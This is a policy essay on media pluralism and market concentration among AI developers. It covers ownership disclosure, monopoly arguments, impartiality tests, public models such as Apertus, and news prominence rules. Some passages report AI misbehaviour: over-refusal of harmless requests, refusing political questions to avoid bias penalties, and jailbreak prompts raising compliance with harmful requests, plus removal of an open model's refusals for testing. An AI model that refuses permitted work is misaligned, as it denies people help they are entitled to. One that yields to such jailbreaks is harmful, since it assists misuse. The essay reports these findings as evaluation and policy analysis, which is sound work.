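Article 6 of the European Act requires media companies to publish basic information about their ownership and the public money they receive, and each country must collect this information in a database. The table sets out a possible version for AI developers. Its last two rows have no counterpart in the Act's list.

| Media companies disclose | Developers could disclose | What this could reveal |
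|---|---|---|
| Owners with enough shares to influence strategy, including states | Investors with significant votes, board seats or vetoes | Whether a government or a rival has a say |
| The people who ultimately own the company | The people who ultimately control it | Who could order a model's retraining |
| Annual income from state advertising | Government contracts, by country and value | What a developer could lose by refusing a request |
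| No equivalent | Main cloud and chip suppliers | Which developers depend on the same company |
| No equivalent | The base model, and any models whose answers it trained on | Which products may share a slant |

Government contracts can be large enough to matter. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That is a modest sum for companies of their size, but a list of such contracts across every agency and country would show whether the total was growing.

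The list of suppliers would reveal dependencies that market shares don't show. Google, for example, competes with Anthropic, invests in it and supplies it with chips and computing power. Governments could go beyond disclosure and limit the stake a cloud company may hold in a developer it supplies. Such a limit would make developers more independent but remove some of the money they use to compete with larger companies.

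Disclosure is inexpensive and would not spread dangerous capabilities, as long as developers did not have to publish details that help thieves find or steal weights. Its effect on value capture would be indirect, because knowing who owns something doesn't prevent capture. Who controls Grok is already public knowledge, and Hungarians could find out who owned their newspapers. The main users would be auditors and regulators, who can't calculate concentration by developer unless companies disclose whose models they use.

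### Whether AI tends towards monopoly

Media rules will not preserve several developers if the market can support only one. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI may be a natural monopoly, meaning a market in which one company can produce the total output at a lower cost than two companies splitting it.

Training a model is expensive, while answering one more question costs little, so a developer's average cost falls as it gains users. Those users also supply data that can improve the model and attract more users. Narechania and Sitaraman want governments to act before one company becomes too powerful to regulate. Their proposals include financing competitors and regulating developers as utilities, with controls on prices and service. They also suggest public AI models and cooperative governance, which would share profits with users.

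In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay for the Minnesota Law Review, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply that training costs are small compared with demand. They use rough figures of $1 billion to train a model such as GPT-5, $5 billion to answer users' questions and over $10 billion in revenue. On these figures, one company could serve the whole market for $6 billion, and two could serve it for $7 billion, about 17% more. If the models were interchangeable, this would still meet the strict definition of a natural monopoly, but the revenue would easily cover the cost of training a second model. They add that models aren't interchangeable, and that some people may pay for both Claude and ChatGPT because each is better at different tasks.

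They also argue that latecomers can catch up cheaply. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 DeepSeek reported training a much better one for just over $5 million. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million in two years. They think user data no longer gives large companies a decisive advantage, because developers now improve models mainly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers.

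DeepSeek's $5 million figure excludes the cost of the research that made the training run possible. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge this and answer that others can now copy the method. They also acknowledge that the leading companies lose a lot of money, and attribute the losses mostly to investment in research and growth. But a company has to keep paying for research to stay among the leaders, and perhaps few can afford to. Their argument is therefore more convincing about followers than about leaders.

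It also doesn't settle the question of value capture. Goldstein and Salib judge market power by prices and quality, and on both measures competition looks healthy. By their account, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (fragments of text) for its o3 model in January 2025 and $1.25 for the better GPT-5 that August. Yet most people still use ChatGPT. A company that can't raise its prices because good alternatives are free may still decide what most users read.

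Utility regulation would probably increase the risk of capture by a government more than any other proposed remedy. Goldstein and Salib oppose it because officials would have to predict which research will succeed, and even leading experts disagree about that. It could also leave a single developer whose income depends on the officials who set its prices. However, a regulated monopoly would have no domestic rivals to race, and there would be fewer sets of weights to guard.

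Goldstein and Salib favour regulating the dangers of AI but treat them as separate from market power. Falling training costs connect the two, because a new company that could match last year's best assistant for a fraction of the price could also match last year's best model at hacking.

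## Impartiality duties, user choice and public AI models

Governments can also use media policy to widen the range of views people encounter without adding another company that trains powerful models. They can require balance within each outlet, protect editors from owners, make other sources easier to find, or pay for a public alternative.

### Balance by law

British broadcasters must report news with "due impartiality". "Due" means appropriate to the subject, so a programme about the shape of the Earth need not give equal time to people who think it is flat. On major political controversies, a broadcaster must include a wide range of significant views, though it can spread them over several linked programmes. Newspapers have no such duty. In 2024 the broadcasting regulator, Ofcom, fined GB News £100,000 for an hour-long programme in which Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, answered an audience's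 questions with little challenge. The channel later won a court case over two other Ofcom rulings.

The United States had a similar rule from 1949, the fairness doctrine, which required broadcasters to cover controversial public issues and present contrasting views. The FCC dropped it in 1987, arguing that it made stations avoid controversy. A station that aired a provocative opinion might have to give critics free time, a risk it could avoid by playing music. The economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa found that news and talk formats became much more common on radio after the repeal, which supports the FCC's argument. But music was also moving from AM to FM at the time, so AM stations needed something else to broadcast. Much of the new talk was one-sided, so variety may have grown across stations while shrinking within each one.

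A developer that faced penalties for slant could likewise avoid controversy by training its model to refuse political questions. Tests of even-handedness therefore have to count refusals. Anthropic uses pairs of prompts that make the same kind of request from opposing political positions, such as an essay for a tax cut and an essay against it. A second model grades whether the two answers show equal depth and engagement. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the test also measures how often a model refuses and how well it presents opposing views.

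The choice of grader affects the result. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5 graded the same answers to 250 prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* leaves out web search because separate systems find and select the sources. The evaluation therefore doesn't cover the part of an assistant that decides which news outlets a user sees, where Carragher and Carley found citations more concentrated than traffic. OpenAI and Anthropic were also evaluating their own products, and Fortune (2025) notes that Anthropic publicised its results while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI".

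The main objection to impartiality rules is that whoever judges balance can use that power to control what they judge. In the 1960s, American Democrats used fairness complaints to pressure right-wing radio stations. In 2012, Moldova's regulator revoked the licence of NIT, a channel that favoured the Communist opposition, for one-sided news. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the decision ten years later. Brogi and Albanesi explain that such a sanction can be legitimate if the regulator has imposed milder ones first, the procedure is fair, and the channel can still broadcast by other means, such as the internet. An AI assistant that loses permission to operate online has no comparable alternative.

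A government could reduce this danger by requiring developers to let any qualified outsider run tests and publish the results, while giving no official the power to penalise a low score. Controlling one tester would then achieve little. The public could also judge the answers. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* collected ratings from people on the left and the right, and a developer could aim for answers that both groups approve of about equally. But people may also approve of answers that are bland or treat a settled fact as an open question. And without penalties, a developer that doesn't mind bad publicity could ignore the results.

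### Several viewpoints from one model

Developers can also train for variety directly. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant read everyday requests to a chatbot and chose among four answers. The answers differed either on religious and traditional versus secular values, or on individual autonomy versus economic and physical security. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers, most of whom work at Meta, then put the same requests to 21 models. In English, nearly all the models gave secular answers that favoured autonomy, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

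Ordinary training can't correct this, because raters can choose only among the answers they see. Someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" may want to hear about faith, but if every answer is secular, no rater's choice will reveal that wish. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, on average 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included one that stressed security. When they asked each model to write four answers together "that represent diverse values", the shares rose to 60% and 53%. One model with this instruction produced better data for learning varied preferences than ordinary sampling from 21 models did.

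These shares are approximate because GPT-4o classified the answers, and its labels matched the researchers' only 80% to 91% of the time. But the improvement is large and suggests that viewpoints can be added without more developers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the method to collect 233,319 comparisons between answers, which they published as the Community Alignment dataset.

A developer could use such data in two ways. It could train a model to set out several outlooks in one answer, which would increase exposure diversity. Or it could match each answer to the user, giving religious people religious answers and secular people secular ones. Matching would probably be more popular, and it would serve people whom current models neglect, but they might see fewer unfamiliar views than they do now. Either way, the variety would be internal pluralism and depend on the developer.

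### Charters, logs and audits

Newspapers have tried to protect internal pluralism by protecting editors. When Rupert Murdoch bought The Times of London in 1981, he promised that its editor would control its political opinions and that independent directors would have to approve any dismissal. The editor, Harold Evans, resigned under pressure a year later. The European Media Freedom Act requires news companies to take measures of their choice to guarantee that editors can decide freely within the outlet's established line. It also forbids governments to interfere in editorial decisions, but an owner can still set the line.

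The nearest equivalent to an editor's charter in AI is a published set of rules for a model's behaviour, such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's. These rules would be more useful if developers also logged every change to a model's training or system prompt, with the name of the person who approved it. xAI, for example, did not name the person behind Grok's "white genocide" replies.

The Swiss model Apertus has a fuller public record. Its developers, a group of public universities and a national computing centre, publish their training data, their code and copies of the model from each stage of training. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports how often each copy refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The larger model refused 2.9% of them after it had learned from sample answers and 67.6% by the end of training. Some of those requests arguably deserved a refusal. Anyone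 can download the copies and find the stage at which refusals rose, and auditors could trace a political slant in the same way.

A charter can't stop an owner determined to break it, as Evans found. But a public rule and a dated log make a breach easy to prove, and rivals and journalists need that proof to make capture damaging to the owner. Closed developers may object that full logs would help competitors copy their models and attackers get round their safeguards. They could instead show the logs to auditors in confidence, as Anthropic has begun to do with its outside safety evaluators, if the auditors are allowed to look for slant as well as danger.

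### Making trusted news easier to find

In Britain, the main public channels are listed first in the on-screen television guide, and the Media Act 2024 gives their apps similar treatment on smart televisions. Placement affects what people watch, as Fox News's channel numbers did. The UK Government's *Plans for prominence of trusted news sources on social media*, from June 2026, sets out options for requiring social media and video-sharing platforms to make news from the BBC, ITV and other "trustworthy providers" easy to find. Ministers consulted on the plans until the end of August. The plans don't mention AI assistants.

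Existing rules only partly cover AI summaries. *From Crisis to Renewal* (2026), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, reviews the relevant laws and finds none of them "fully equipped" to deal with such summaries.

| Law | What it offers | Where it falls short for AI summaries |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Google must assess risks to media pluralism before it launches a feature | Publishers have complained in Germany, with no result by April 2026 |
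| EU Digital Markets Act | Google may not favour its own products in search results | Fixed duties that have proved hard to adapt |
| UK Media Act | Prominence for public broadcasters on television devices | Doesn't apply to AI answers |
| UK digital competition law | The regulator can write specific rules for Google | Narrow, and payment for publishers postponed |

Interface expects competition law to work fastest. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority began consulting in January 2026 on rules that would require Google to rank publishers fairly in its summaries and credit them. The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025, but complex cases can take up to five years. Both efforts concern Google, although most chatbot conversations take place on ChatGPT.

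Interface also cites a test by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, in which four AI tools answered 100 questions about British news. One outlet supplied 34% of the journalistic citations. The test was small, and the researchers ran it only once. A prominence rule could require assistants to link to several qualifying outlets with different owners when they answer questions about news.

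Somebody would then have to decide which outlets qualify, and a government could use the list to reward friendly ones. The Media Freedom Act has a partial solution, which Brogi and Albanesi describe. Media companies that want special treatment from very large platforms declare that they are editorially independent, follow recognised standards and review any AI-generated content. Civil society groups can report doubtful declarations. No ministry approves the list, but the platform can reject a declaration. If the same system applied to AI assistants, the developer could reject declarations and would therefore have the power that the rule is meant to limit.

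Prominence can also reduce variety. If every answer had to start with the BBC, which already has 40% of British online news traffic, other outlets would be even harder to find. Rotating the links among qualifying outlets would avoid this. Interface suggests "nutrition labels" that tell users what kinds of sources an answer draws on. These labels would not require a list of approved outlets, but readers would have to pay attention to them, and few readers click on citations now.

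### Defaults and portable histories

From May 2027 the Media Freedom Act will give people the right to change the default settings on devices and interfaces that control access to programmes. A viewer could put a different broadcaster's app first on a television. The right doesn't cover the assistant on a phone, but lawmakers could require phones to show a choice screen, a menu where each new owner chooses which assistant to use.

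Evidence from search engines suggests that a menu alone would change little. In an American experiment by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues, asking Google users to choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points. Paying users to try Bing for two weeks had a much larger effect, and a third of them preferred to keep it afterwards. When the researchers changed the default to Bing, many people never changed it back. A free trial of a second assistant would therefore probably do more than a menu. Changing defaults without asking would do more still, but it works because people aren't paying attention, so it doesn't really give them a choice.

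Switching would also be easier if people could take their chat histories and preferences with them in a standard format. The handoff documents in the experiment by Velez and colleagues were an improvised version of this. But a full history can reveal a person's politics, so the new assistant could flatter its user from the first day. People could delete what they don't want to pass on, though many won't bother. Portability could also help people who never switch. If users can leave easily, a developer risks losing more of them when someone exposes a slant in its model, so a government would have to offer the developer more to accept a slant.

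In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) propose automating most of the work of choosing a model. A program called a router would send each question to whichever of thousands of models best fits the user's preferences, and independent "judge" programs would score the models for accuracy, ethics and bias. Small specialist models could then reach people who only use one app. Several of the researchers work for Martian, a company that builds routers. Their proposal would also make the router's owner the new gatekeeper, and a single dominant router would be as tempting to capture as a single dominant assistant. But rival routers are easier to sustain than rival leading models because a router costs far less to build.

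### Public broadcasters and public models

All of these measures leave private companies in charge of the main assistants. Public broadcasting goes further by funding an alternative to private companies. The political scientist Stuart Soroka and colleagues found, in a study of several countries, that people who watched public television news knew more about current affairs than similar people who watched commercial news. How much more they knew varied between countries, partly with the broadcaster's legal independence and the share of its funding that was public. But governments can influence public broadcasters, as Berlusconi's did in Italy, so the Media Freedom Act requires stable funding for them and limits governments' power to dismiss their managers.

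Apertus is one of the most developed attempts to do the same for AI. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the first version in September 2025 and version 1.5 in July 2026. EPFL's *Apertus* puts the public investment in this and related models at over 10 million GPU-hours (hours of use of one advanced chip). If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, that would be about $20 million before salaries, a fiftieth of the $1 billion that Goldstein and Salib use as a rough cost for training GPT-5. According to the first version's technical report, *Apertus* (2025), the main training run could be repeated in about 90 days on 4,096 chips.

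That budget is not enough to build a model close to the best. On a difficult test of academic and professional knowledge, Xu and colleagues report 56.4% for the larger Apertus 1.5 and 81.9% for a version of Alibaba's Qwen with less than half as many parameters. The smaller Apertus follows instructions better than any model of similar size in their comparison, but Qwen's small model beats it even on questions about Switzerland, by 67.9% to 64.6%. Both versions of Apertus invent answers to most short factual questions about real people and things.

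*Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports four million downloads of the model, at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 adapted versions. The canton of Ticino is switching to Apertus for automatic translation of its official documents, partly because its migration office handles personal papers in several languages. The Zurich digital agency Liip has tested the model but not yet used it for clients. An engineer at a company that uses Apertus estimates that the first version launched about two years behind the best American models.

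Apertus is therefore useful to institutions, but few people are likely to consult it about politics or a family quarrel. Oleg Lavrovsky, its project lead for community work, told Ibrahim it was never meant to rival ChatGPT. It may reach more people through adapted versions, or as it improves. In September, Apertus's researchers arranged to receive voluntary feedback from users of Lumo, an assistant made by the Swiss company Proton, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026).

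Public ownership hasn't made Apertus fully independent of commercial models either. To teach the smaller Apertus model to follow their published charter, the developers had one of Alibaba's Qwen models read its answers and suggest improvements. They also tried having Apertus criticise its own answers, which made it follow the charter better but worsened its mathematics, so they used Qwen. In some languages Apertus identifies another company as its maker, probably because its training text includes other models' output.

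One objection to public models is that the state that pays for them can steer them. Switzerland's arrangement makes steering harder to hide, since outsiders can inspect the training data, the charter and the model at each stage, but a government could still cut off the computing power. Public models from several countries would be safer than one country's alone, and some shared projects already exist. AI Singapore has adapted Apertus and other models for Southeast Asian languages. Mozilla describes a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that builds its own speech models under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that made them.

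### Which measures add dangerous capability

| Measure | Range of views people meet | Holders of dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness tests | Wider, unless models respond by refusing | No change |
| Training for several viewpoints | Wider if each answer offers several, possibly narrower if answers match the user | No change |
| Charters, logs and audits | Protected from secret narrowing | No change if auditors keep the weights secure |
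| Prominence for trusted news | Wider or narrower, depending on the list | No change |
| Choice screens, portability and routers | Wider for people who use them | No direct change, but smaller developers gain money for stronger models |
| A public model well behind the leaders | Wider for its few users | Little change |
| A public model as good as the leaders | Potentially much wider | One more, or anyone at all if the weights are open |

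Most measures that don't change the number of developers also let the largest one keep its users. Its assistant would show them more views, but a single change of owner or policy could still affect all those users. Choice screens and portability reduce that dependence only if people switch to another developer.

Public models could reduce it more, but at present they add little danger, largely because they are weak. Xu and colleagues say that the main defence against malicious use of the public model Apertus is its limited ability, since anyone can retrain an open model to stop refusing. Its smaller version complied with 1.3% of direct harmful requests, but with 31.5% when testers used human-written prompts designed to get round its safeguards. Before release, the developers removed the model's refusals and tested what it could do without them. This test is sensible for any open release,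 though a more capable model might fail it.

A government that wanted a better public assistant without spreading new capabilities could adapt an existing open-weight model, as AI Singapore does, but the assistant would inherit some of the original developer's choices. It could instead train a leading model and keep the weights closed. The government could then withdraw the model if people misused it, but outsiders would lose much of the access that lets them check whether the government has slanted it.
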